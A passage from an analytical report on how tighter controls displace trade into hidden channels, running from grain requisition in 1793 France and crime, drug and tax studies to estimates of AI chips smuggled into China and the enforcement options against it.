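The causes of the shortage around Toulouse are even harder to separate. Gerard writes that the ceiling of May 1793 emptied the markets because peasants sold their crops in neighbouring departments that ignored the rules. Requisitions for the army fighting Spain then made the scarcity worse. The department raised its ceiling from 33 to 42 livres a sack, but the markets stayed empty. This suggests that the higher price was not enough to bring grain back while outside buyers and the army were competing for it, though some owners may have been waiting for the ceiling to rise again.

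Shortages of labour and transport are hard to separate from requisition. Farmers who missed their quotas blamed a lack of threshers and carts. This was a convenient excuse, but it could also be true, especially where the army had taken the men or officials had requisitioned the carts.

The hunger in Versailles after the price ceilings ended is evidence against blaming seizure for most of the shortage. The law of December 1794 let districts requisition grain for their markets for only one more month, later extended by two months for Versailles, and growers increasingly ignored the orders. Versailles's bread ration fell to eight ounces a day in March 1795 and to two ounces on 16 April. The harsh winter and the collapse of the paper currency make it hard to isolate the effect of ending requisitions. Still, Versailles had been living partly on grain taken from other districts, and it went hungrier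 when those deliveries dried up.

This evidence does not support a percentage estimate. Seizures help explain which places went short, such as Mantes, more than how much food France lacked. Where they took grain from districts with a real surplus, they may have reduced the total shortage.

### The case for requisition

Eschassériaux, speaking for the Committee of Public Safety in October 1794, said that requisition had worked wonders. He had an interest in saying so, because the Committee wanted to keep a reformed version of the system. But France had 1.2 million men under arms, and ordinary trade might not have been able to gather and deliver enough food for them so quickly. The armies did stay in the field through 1794, so they must have been fed.

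The towns offer some support too. Sanyal found a striking absence of food riots in Seine-et-Oise between September 1793 and December 1794, despite the empty markets. She doubts that fear of the Terror fully explains this, since governments had always punished rioters harshly and people had rioted anyway. She argues that people blamed selfish farmers for what went wrong because the government was at last controlling the grain trade as they had demanded. There was also little grain left for rioters to seize. She notes that the historians Georges Lefebvre and Albert Mathiez believed the controls had secured people a bare minimum of food, and she thinks Seine-et-Oise would have fared much worse without its officials' efforts.

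Even the Committee's defence of requisition listed many failures. Agents had issued confused and sometimes impossible orders, and people had gone without beside full storehouses because everything inside was under requisition. The Committee's draft law would have ended unlimited requisitions and required each order to state the quantity, deadline and payment date, and to draw on the nearest districts where possible. The Convention had the draft printed but postponed the decision.

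## What displacement is and how it could be measured

The French records show that people sold butter in alleys under the General Maximum and that Mantes went hungry while its grain went to Paris. They don't show how much of the butter trade moved into the alleys because of the law. Comparing the Maximum with modern controls requires that kind of figure, or at least a clear idea of what it would measure.

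### What counts as displacement

Displacement is the part of the supply or use blocked in one channel that reappears in another because of the block. Because this is a causal claim, testing it means comparing what happened in the second channel after a tightening with what would have happened there without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they estimate it, usually from a similar place or product that the tightening didn't cover.

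Suppose a government bans sales of a certain chip to a certain country, and investigators then find smugglers bringing in 500 a month. If smugglers were already bringing in 500 a month before the ban, perhaps to avoid import duty, the smuggling would have happened anyway and displacement is zero.

If smuggling instead rises from 500 to 800, the extra 300 could be displacement or could come from growing demand for the chip. If smuggling into a neighbouring country whose rules did not change also rose by 60 per cent, the ban probably caused little of the increase.

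Blocked supply can also disappear. The chip maker might respond to the ban by no longer making chips for that country, which would leave smugglers nothing to carry. Wheat counts as displaced if a French farmer sold it at night, but not if he never sowed it.

A company that can't buy the banned chip might legally buy a slower one made in its own country. This lawful replacement matters a great deal to a government that wants to deny capability, and researchers can measure it in much the same way as smuggling. But adding these purchases to the count of smuggled chips exaggerates the black market that the ban created.

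Displacement also differs from requisition, which shifted shortages from some buyers to others. If officials order a chipmaker to send 20 of its 100 chips to hospitals, its other customers get 20 fewer, but nobody gets a blocked chip by another route.

### The displacement ratio

Let B be the fall that a tightening causes in the open channel, and E the rise that it causes in another channel. The displacement ratio is

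d = E / B

Both quantities are differences from what would have happened without the tightening. If a ban cuts open sales by 1,000 chips, and smuggling reaches 800 when it would otherwise have reached 600, then E is 200 and d is 0.2.

When d is 0, none of the blocked use reappears in the second channel. When d is between 0 and 1, some of it does, but total use across the two channels falls. When d is 1, the second channel gains as much use as the first loses, so the total stays the same. When d is above 1, the tightening has increased the total.

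*Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) uses a model of importers who evade customs duty to explain how the ratio could exceed 1. Each method of evasion has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company. It also has a running cost that rises with the square of the share of goods smuggled, since smuggling on a large scale is harder to hide. Importers choose the method that leaves them with the most money.

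In an invented example, an importer owes 100 in duty. Her current smuggling method has no fixed cost, and smuggling a share s of her goods costs her 100s². Her best choice is to smuggle half, which saves her 50 in duty and costs 25, for a gain of 25. A second method costs 10 to set up and 80s² to run. Her best choice with that method would be to smuggle 62.5 per cent of her goods, for a gain of 21.25, so she keeps her current method.

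Inspectors then double the running cost of the first method. She can now make at most 12.5 from it, so she pays to set up the second method and smuggles 62.5 per cent of her goods instead of 50, which gives a d of 1.25. An importer who owes only 40 would lose money by setting up the second method, so he keeps the first and cuts his smuggling from 20 per cent of his goods to 10, which gives a d of 0. In Yang's model, importers gain from switching only when the duty owed exceeds a threshold that depends on the costs of the two methods.

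Yang tested this on a customs reform in the Philippines. From late 1989 to early 1992, the government required inspection before shipment only for goods from nine Asian countries, and initially exempted shipments with a declared value below $5,000. Importers exploited the exemption by splitting up shipments or understating their value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. Yang used imports from countries outside the inspection programme as the comparison group.

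Importers of goods from the nine countries made less use of the exemption, but they sent more goods through duty-free export processing zones, a shift equal to 2.7 per cent of all imports from those countries. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance stayed the same, which is consistent with a d of 1 but does not prove it. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, as the model predicts.

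### Total use and unobserved use

The ratio describes how much use moves, but a government may also care how much it can see. Let m be the share of open use that the controlling body observes, and h the share of hidden use that it observes. A tightening removes B(1 − m) units of unobserved use from the open channel. It adds E(1 − h) units in the hidden one, which is the same as dB(1 − h). Unobserved use therefore rises when

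d > (1 − m) / (1 − h)

B cancels out, so the size of the tightening affects how much unobserved use changes but not whether it rises or falls.

For example, an open channel might carry 100 units of use while the hidden channel starts empty. The authorities observe 90 per cent of open use and 10 per cent of hidden use. Tighter controls then block 60 units in the open channel. If d, the share of blocked use that moves to the hidden channel, is 0.4, 24 units reappear there.

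| Units of use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open channel | 100 | 40 |
| Hidden channel | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 64 |
| Observed | 90 | 38.4 |
| Unobserved | 10 | 25.6 |

Total use fell by 36 per cent, but unobserved use more than doubled. A supporter and a critic of the control could agree on every number and still disagree about whether it worked, because the supporter cares about denying access and the critic cares about being able to observe use.

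The threshold in this example is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, so even a small amount of displacement increases unobserved use. If the authorities had observed only 20 per cent of open use, the threshold would be 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The same tightening would then have cut unobserved use from 80 units to 53.6, even though the same 24 units moved into hidden channels.

Displacement therefore reduces visibility most where the open channel was well monitored. Model companies can see much more of how their products are used than chip sellers can, so the same d could mean more unobserved use of models but less unobserved use of chips.

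The formula assumes that m and h stay the same, but either could change. A government that tightens a rule might also hire more inspectors, which would raise h. The formula also treats all units alike. If the buyers who move to unmonitored channels are the ones the government most wanted to watch, the rise from 10 to 25.6 understates the problem.

The hardest part in practice is estimating E, because people in a hidden channel try not to be counted. In the example, the authorities would observe 2.4 hidden units. If they know they catch a tenth of all hidden units, they can infer that there are 24. If they actually catch a twentieth, there are 48, and d is 0.8 rather than 0.4. More inspections would also find more hidden units even if the channel had not grown.

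### Does crime just move around the corner?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades because critics of better locks, brighter street lights and extra patrols often object that offenders will simply go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular situation. Together, the evaluations allowed more than 570 checks, for instance on whether crime had moved to another street or time of day.

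Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure did not cover, which makes both E and d negative. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute this wider fall to offenders who are unsure how far the extra risk extends, or who overestimate how much less rewarding crime has become.

The 26 per cent is the share of checks in which two reviewers saw evidence "consistent with" displacement, however much or little crime had moved, so it does not mean that d was 0.26. Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare amounts. In those, when crime moved to other places, it rose there by less on average than the measure had reduced it, so d was typically below 1.

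The review has less evidence on the kind of displacement most relevant to export controls. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police, nearly half the checks were for crime moving to another place. Only 49 were for a change of tactics, which is closer to what a buyer does by switching from an authorised dealer to a smuggler, and displacement appeared in 11 of those. The guide also acknowledges that studies may miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or take up crimes that are harder to detect.

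Many of the studies were also small. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) points out that the median study of extra policing at crime "hot spots" had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and that some studies looked for displaced crime only within a block or two. But *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering larger areas, also concludes that displacement was uncommon.

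Blattman and his colleagues ran a much bigger experiment with the city of Bogotá. They took 1,919 stretches of street with security problems and randomly assigned them to extra police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. For eight months, the extra patrols raised police time on 756 of the streets from 92 minutes a day to 169. The researchers also tracked crime on almost 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

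Their best estimate is that the treated streets had about 100 fewer reported crimes while the city as a whole had about 800 more, which implies that roughly 900 crimes moved or were added elsewhere, for a d of about 9. That figure is unreliable because neither the reduction of 100 nor the citywide increase was statistically distinguishable from zero, and dividing by a B that might be zero can produce almost any ratio. The experiment does appear to rule out a fall in citywide crime of more than 2 or 3 per cent, which is a small gain at most for twice as much police time.

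Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a more sustained motive, such as theft by someone who needs money, are more likely to move elsewhere than crimes of passion.

### Drug routes in Mexico

Drug trafficking has about as sustained a motive as any crime. It is also an example of a hidden channel that a careful researcher can learn a lot about, though much may remain unknown.

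From late 2006 the Mexican government, led by the National Action Party (PAN), cracked down on drug traffickers, and mayors from the party helped. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) compares towns where a PAN candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Towns that voted heavily for the PAN may differ from others in many ways, but the winner of a very close election is nearly random, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to who won.

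Dell modelled the road network to find out where the drugs went. In the simplest version, traffickers take the shortest route from the places that produce drugs to the US border or a major port, avoiding any town with a narrowly elected PAN mayor. Each time such a mayor takes office, the model predicts which other towns will gain a trafficking route. Dell then compared the predictions with confidential records of drug seizures, which she had not used to draw these routes.

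When a town gained a predicted route, the chance that the authorities seized Mexican-produced drugs there in a given month rose from 5.4 to 7 per cent, and the value of the seizures rose by about 18 per cent. Police in those towns might have started looking harder, so Dell also checked cocaine, which comes from South America and generally travels through Mexico by different roads. Cocaine seizures did not increase, which suggests that h had stayed roughly constant and that the traffic had moved. But when Dell extended the period to include elections up to 2010, the effect on the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant.

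Even with these data, Dell could not calculate what share of the drugs had moved, because that would require knowing how much each route carried beforehand and how the chance of seizure changed during a crackdown. Her study is good evidence that E was above zero, but it doesn't give a value for d. She doubts that the drug war greatly reduced the drug supply for long, partly because Mexican heroin's share of the US market grew during the crackdown.

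The crackdown also increased violence directly, and Dell estimates that this effect was about 30 times as large as the extra violence that displacement caused along the new routes. In towns where the PAN narrowly won, there were 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people, mostly because rival traffickers fought over territory that the crackdown had made easier to take.

### From a legal drug to an illegal one

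The painkiller OxyContin is a closer parallel to blocked sales, because its users moved from a product with a legal market to heroin, which had none. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was hard to crush and therefore hard to snort or inject. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) found that heroin deaths began climbing the next month. The heroin death rate quadrupled over four years.

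Deaths from other opioids had been rising quickly and then levelled off, so B here consists mostly of deaths that would have occurred if the earlier trend had continued. Someone who compared only the totals before and after would have missed them. Nationally, Evans and his co-authors could not reject the hypothesis that one heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, which would be a d of 1.

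After the change, growth in combined deaths slowed in states where people had used a lot of oxycodone, OxyContin's active ingredient, and heroin was relatively scarce, but not in states where both drugs were common.

The result also depends on what the researcher counts. The number of people misusing opioids or heroin probably fell, which would put d below 1 when measured in users. But Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that 0.5 per cent of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15 per cent of people misusing painkillers. Even if only a minority of users switched to heroin, the added deaths could therefore cancel out the lives saved among everyone else.

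### Why some blocked demand stays blocked

For d to reach 1, the hidden channel has to make up for everyone the tightening deters. That is hard when hidden goods cost more, arrive late or carry a risk of prison, because some people will decide they don't want them that badly. After policing and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade, which they had taken up as an easy way to make money. Offenders also tend to stick to places and methods they know. Even determined offenders need time to learn new ones, so there is less crime in the meantime.

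Displacement comes closest to complete when the alternative is easy and already available. In Ecuador, the tax authority wrote to firms to say it had found unreported revenue on their tax returns, and most ignored the letter (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal 2017, *Dodging the Taxman*). Those that responded declared more revenue, but for every extra dollar they also declared 96 cents of extra costs, which were harder for the authority to check. Firms only had to enter a different number on a form to do this. Measured in taxable profit, d was 0.96, and Carrillo and colleagues describe the result as a minor gain in tax.

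Smuggling a rack of chips takes much more effort than casual shoplifting, but a large AI company also has much more at stake than a shoplifter and can spread the cost of a front company over many purchases. A student who loses access to one chatbot may just use another. Estimates of displacement (d) for AI controls should therefore differ a good deal between buyers, and an estimate for one channel does not reliably predict displacement in another.

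## Chips smuggled into China

Researchers have worked hard to count the AI chips smuggled into China, but they know much less about how many chips Chinese companies would have bought lawfully if the United States had let them. Calculating a displacement ratio requires both numbers.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate. Its median is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which was generally lawful at the time.

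Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e that it had bought lawfully or made at home. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of the country's total at the bottom of that interval and well over half at the top.

### Counting at both ends of the trade

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China separately at each end of the trade, where chips leave lawful supply abroad and where they reach users in China, and then combined the results.

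For the outside end, the researchers added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The total was about 282,000 H100e. They reduced it to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends most on how the number of detected chips is scaled up to a total. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, with a median of about 25 per cent. (A note to the same report puts the top of the range at 60.) Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch AI drew partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent).

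A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. The middle of Epoch AI's range for each of the two largest cases, plus all the smaller cases in full, comes to about 190,000 H100e. The researchers also assumed that reporting is typically about 80 per cent accurate, which cuts this to about 150,000. The true total is then about 190,000 if investigators detect 80 per cent of smuggled chips, 600,000 if they detect 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI's full simulation of this end gave a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the guess about detection can account for nearly all of the spread.

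To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips, though the papers spoke to only 25 and 11 of them, respectively. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. After adding an allowance for chips that users import without a dealer, it reached a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

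The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two, which makes its interval narrower than either of theirs. The narrower interval is reasonable only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Five cases appear in both lists, but they total only about 9,000 H100e. It would be more serious if both methods relied on exaggerated press reports, because that would raise both estimates.

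### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures in those listings implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

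Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, used the CNAS estimate as the starting point for one covering 2025. Epoch AI compared the medians with its own:

| | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that 24 to 30 per cent more chips were smuggled than CNAS did, but its estimates of their total computing power were more than 50 per cent higher because it assumed that the chips were better. For 2024, it estimated that about 83 per cent were from the generation that includes the H100, while CNAS estimated 67 per cent and counted more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

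The estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number, Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting dealers, and all three relied on much the same journalism.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, supply about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list. No court has tried either one.

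Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. According to the office's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, falsely presenting itself as the final user. The prosecutors specifically alleged that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went there.

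The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice, as Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. Sun's plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that also charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he ordered servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China, some with military ties. Shao and the Taiwan manager are fugitives.

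Megaspeed was already under suspicion because it had imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, while the servers Nvidia had catalogued held only about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100e. Some could have been in transit, in storage or with another buyer outside China, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

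Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become less definite about whether Megaspeed diverted chips. In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, it had not. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, noted that in the Senate version two days later he said only that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed's former head.

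The December indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. In April its researchers thought that Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case were different companies with different suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that Liaw arranged for more than 1,000 servers to be bought through a Japanese front company and shipped to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). Such servers commonly hold eight chips, so the overlap could be 8,000 chips or more if Megaspeed's import records included them. The two cases together account for about 130,000 chips, so removing the overlap would lower the estimate, but not drastically.

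In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Two Supermicro employees were also charged, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). At eight chips each, the servers would hold just over 1,000 chips, so the case matters less for its size than for the alleged involvement of Nvidia staff.

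Admissions of guilt cover far fewer chips. Epoch AI's list includes 1,776 H100s that a company called Hao Global diverted and that, according to a plea deal, probably reached China. These chips make up less than 1 per cent of the list's total.

### Small purchases in public records

Public records in China offer some evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 a chip. C4ADS also used trade records to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

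The institutions bought these chips fairly openly. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a contract in which a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s through a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The chips were often a small part of the order. One entry in the accompanying list, from Shanghai Maritime University, is a tender that had not yet produced a contract, so it shows only what the university wanted to buy.

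A chip bought in 2025 wasn't necessarily smuggled that year. The United States has restricted exports of A100s to China only since October 2022, so some of those sold later could have entered lawfully before then. C4ADS argues that its totals almost certainly understate the trade, which is likely, since it counted only chips named in documents. But nobody can work out from 56 chips whether the national total is 200,000 or a million. They are better evidence that a public institution in China could list a restricted chip in a contract without much fear.

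### The H20 licence of 2025

The H20 licence requirement, which ran from 9 April 2025 until July, is the nearest thing to an experiment because it was sudden and applied to a particular class of chip. If it increased smuggling, those months ought to be a good place to look for the rise.

Lawful sales fell. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders in its first quarter, but that figure understates the loss because the quarter ended on 27 April, less than three weeks after the licence requirement began. Earlier sales are a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. That period was at most about fifteen months, so sales averaged at least $3.5 billion, or 43,000 H100e, every three months.

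The Financial Times reported $1 billion of chip smuggling during the months of the ban. Epoch AI estimates that this amounted to about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s in computing power, assuming that just over half were B200s. The reported smuggling equaled about 30% of the lost H20 sales in dollars but about 100% in computing power, because the smuggled chips provided more than three times as much computing power per dollar as H20s.

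Neither figure is a displacement ratio, because smuggling had been going on long before April. The ratio depends on how much of the $1 billion trade would have happened without the licence requirement:

| Share that would have happened anyway | Ratio in dollars | Ratio in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.29 | 1.0 |

If the reporters traced only part of the trade, the true ratios could be higher than those in the last two rows.

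Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024, some 52,000 H100e, were smuggled in the last three months of the year. That is more than the Financial Times found during the H20 ban, but it doesn't show that smuggling fell. Only Epoch's figure includes an allowance for undetected chips, so it can't serve as the missing baseline for the newspaper's.

Comparing Epoch AI's estimates for different quarters doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers assumed that some dealers could sell far more chips during the ban than at other times, because the newspaper had reported on one dealer with almost $400 million in sales. Part of any increase in their model therefore comes from that assumption.

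Smugglers also began getting a much better product in the same month that the H20 became unavailable. According to Epoch AI, the Supermicro indictment describes diversions of B200s starting in April. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May, but buyers probably ordered at least some of them before 9 April, and so not in response to the new rule. The scheme had begun in 2024, and the servers had to be ordered, assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan. Some of them may also be part of the $1 billion that the Financial Times reported, so the two figures can't be added together.

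Epoch AI notes that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when Washington announced that H20 sales could resume. This is the best evidence of displacement. Exporting the B200 to China was still illegal, so the apparent fall suggests that some buyers had been using smuggled chips in place of H20s.

China's own limits on H20 imports confounded the second half of the experiment. Epoch AI could not tell whether black-market sales recovered when lawful sales did not return. A company that bought a smuggled B200 in autumn 2025 might have done so because of American controls on the B200, Chinese limits on the H20, or both.

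The displacement ratio for the controls as a whole is unknown, because nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have bought without them. Hardly anyone would smuggle these chips if exporting them were legal, so nearly all of the estimated 660,000 H100e counts as a result of the controls. In a hypothetical example, the ratio would be 0.66 if the controls blocked 1 million H100e of lawful sales, and 0.22 if they blocked 3 million. The real total of blocked sales depends on prices, Chinese policy and how much Nvidia could have produced.

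### Do the controls leak, or do they bind?

CNAS concludes from the scale of the smuggling that it has probably done significant damage to American efforts to limit China's access to advanced AI. That conclusion is hard to dispute if a third of China's computing power arrived illegally. The smuggled chips include some of Nvidia's best, and prosecutors allege that some went to customers with military ties, the buyers it is most important to stop.

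People don't usually pay smugglers for something they can easily buy legally. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* quotes Leland Miller, of a commission that advises Congress on China, who took the Supermicro case as a sign of "enormous desperation" for advanced chips. If he is right, lawful supplies fell well short of what Chinese buyers wanted, and the controls were probably one reason.

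Prices support this reading. Epoch AI reports that black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million. A buyer willing to pay only $70 million for the first lot would have gone without. Buyers paid these premiums even though Nvidia won't service the machines.

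The same premium gives smugglers a reason to take the risk. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the grey market in chips, who said that the controls had created an artificial scarcity and that "the money is just too good". Butter sellers in Paris faced a similar choice in 1793. A high premium is therefore evidence that a control binds and a reason to expect people to break it.

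However, CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article headlined "Nvidia's AI chips are cheaper to rent in China than US", and low rents are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. They may be weak evidence about whether a company can rent the thousands of connected chips it needs for one training run, since a market can have plenty of small clusters for rent and few large ones.

Some would-be smugglers also failed. Prosecutors allege that three people tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, supposedly for use in Thailand, and that most of the servers contained controlled chips. Gerut reports that a company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and that an attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed. In a Florida case, 400 A100s allegedly reached China, but law enforcement stopped two later shipments that included more powerful chips. The buyers may have found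 other suppliers, but these failures are evidence that evading the controls was not easy for everyone.

On Epoch AI's median estimate, a great many chips were smuggled into China, but Chinese companies could still have had far fewer than they wanted, so the smuggling is compatible with the price premium. The better test of denial is how much computing power China would have had without the controls, rather than whether they stopped all smuggling, which they did not. The evidence on prices suggests that China would have had more.

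### Enforcement and its budget

BIS has had little money to police this trade. CNAS put the agency's whole budget at $191 million in 2025 and supported a White House request for $313 million. CNAS also estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had made about $140 million in profit, more than twice what BIS spent on enforcement in a year.

Congress has since approved an extra $44 million, according to Gerut, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the export-control workforce. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026. Most of that total did not involve smuggled AI chips, since $252 million came from a maker of chipmaking equipment and $95 million from a settlement over chip-design technology.

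More investigators should catch more smugglers, but a lawyer who handles export cases told Gerut that most investigations take years. The prosecutions of 2026 therefore mostly concern what people allegedly did from 2023 to 2025. An increase in cases could reflect better enforcement, more smuggling, or both.

CNAS also wants to pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US financial regulator does under a programme that pays 10 to 30 per cent. An employee at a server company may lose her job for informing, but she has less to lose than a Parisian with a regular butter supplier did in 1793. Penalties can fund rewards only if the offender has money that a court can reach, which is more likely with a large American manufacturer than with a front company overseas.

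Another proposal is to legally require sellers to check buyers more closely before the chips leave the factory. Jack Burnham, who favours this, argues in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) that the law concentrates on stopping exports and does too little about purchases inside the United States. Honest buyers would face some extra paperwork and delay, and the reliability of the checks would depend on the information sellers receive.

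Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed. Burnham recalls that in 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

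### Checking where a chip is

A location check would do more than any other remedy to help measure smuggling. CNAS proposes software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. BIS could make regular proof a condition of export licences. Lawmakers have introduced bills to require location tracking in advanced chips.

One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because ordinary network delays could also explain it.

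With regular location checks, BIS would know how many exported chips had stopped passing them, and which exporters and buyers had handled those chips. Researchers could then replace some of the guesswork about detection rates with a count. In Megaspeed's case, a check might have revealed the missing chips months before reporters compared its imports with its data centres.

One serious objection is that a new requirement might do nothing about hundreds of thousands of older chips if, as Tang and Tran thought, only Nvidia's newest chips support its location software. Another is that a chip that stops responding could be in China, but could also be broken, switched off or on a network that its owner has isolated for security. BIS will accuse honest customers if it treats every unresponsive chip as smuggled, but the check loses much of its value if BIS ignores those chips.

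Lawful buyers may also dislike hardware that reports its location to an American company or government, and some might choose another supplier. Supporters can reply that the check only needs to show that a chip is outside China, not its exact address, and that buyers who want the most powerful chips can reasonably accept this. This answers the privacy concern well, but a bigger problem remains, because a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet while the chip passes every location check.

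## Computing power rented outside China

Until November 2026, a company in Beijing that used a chip in Malaysia over the internet usually broke no American rule, because BIS controlled who could receive an advanced chip, and a customer who rents a chip doesn't receive it.

### Why renting was lawful

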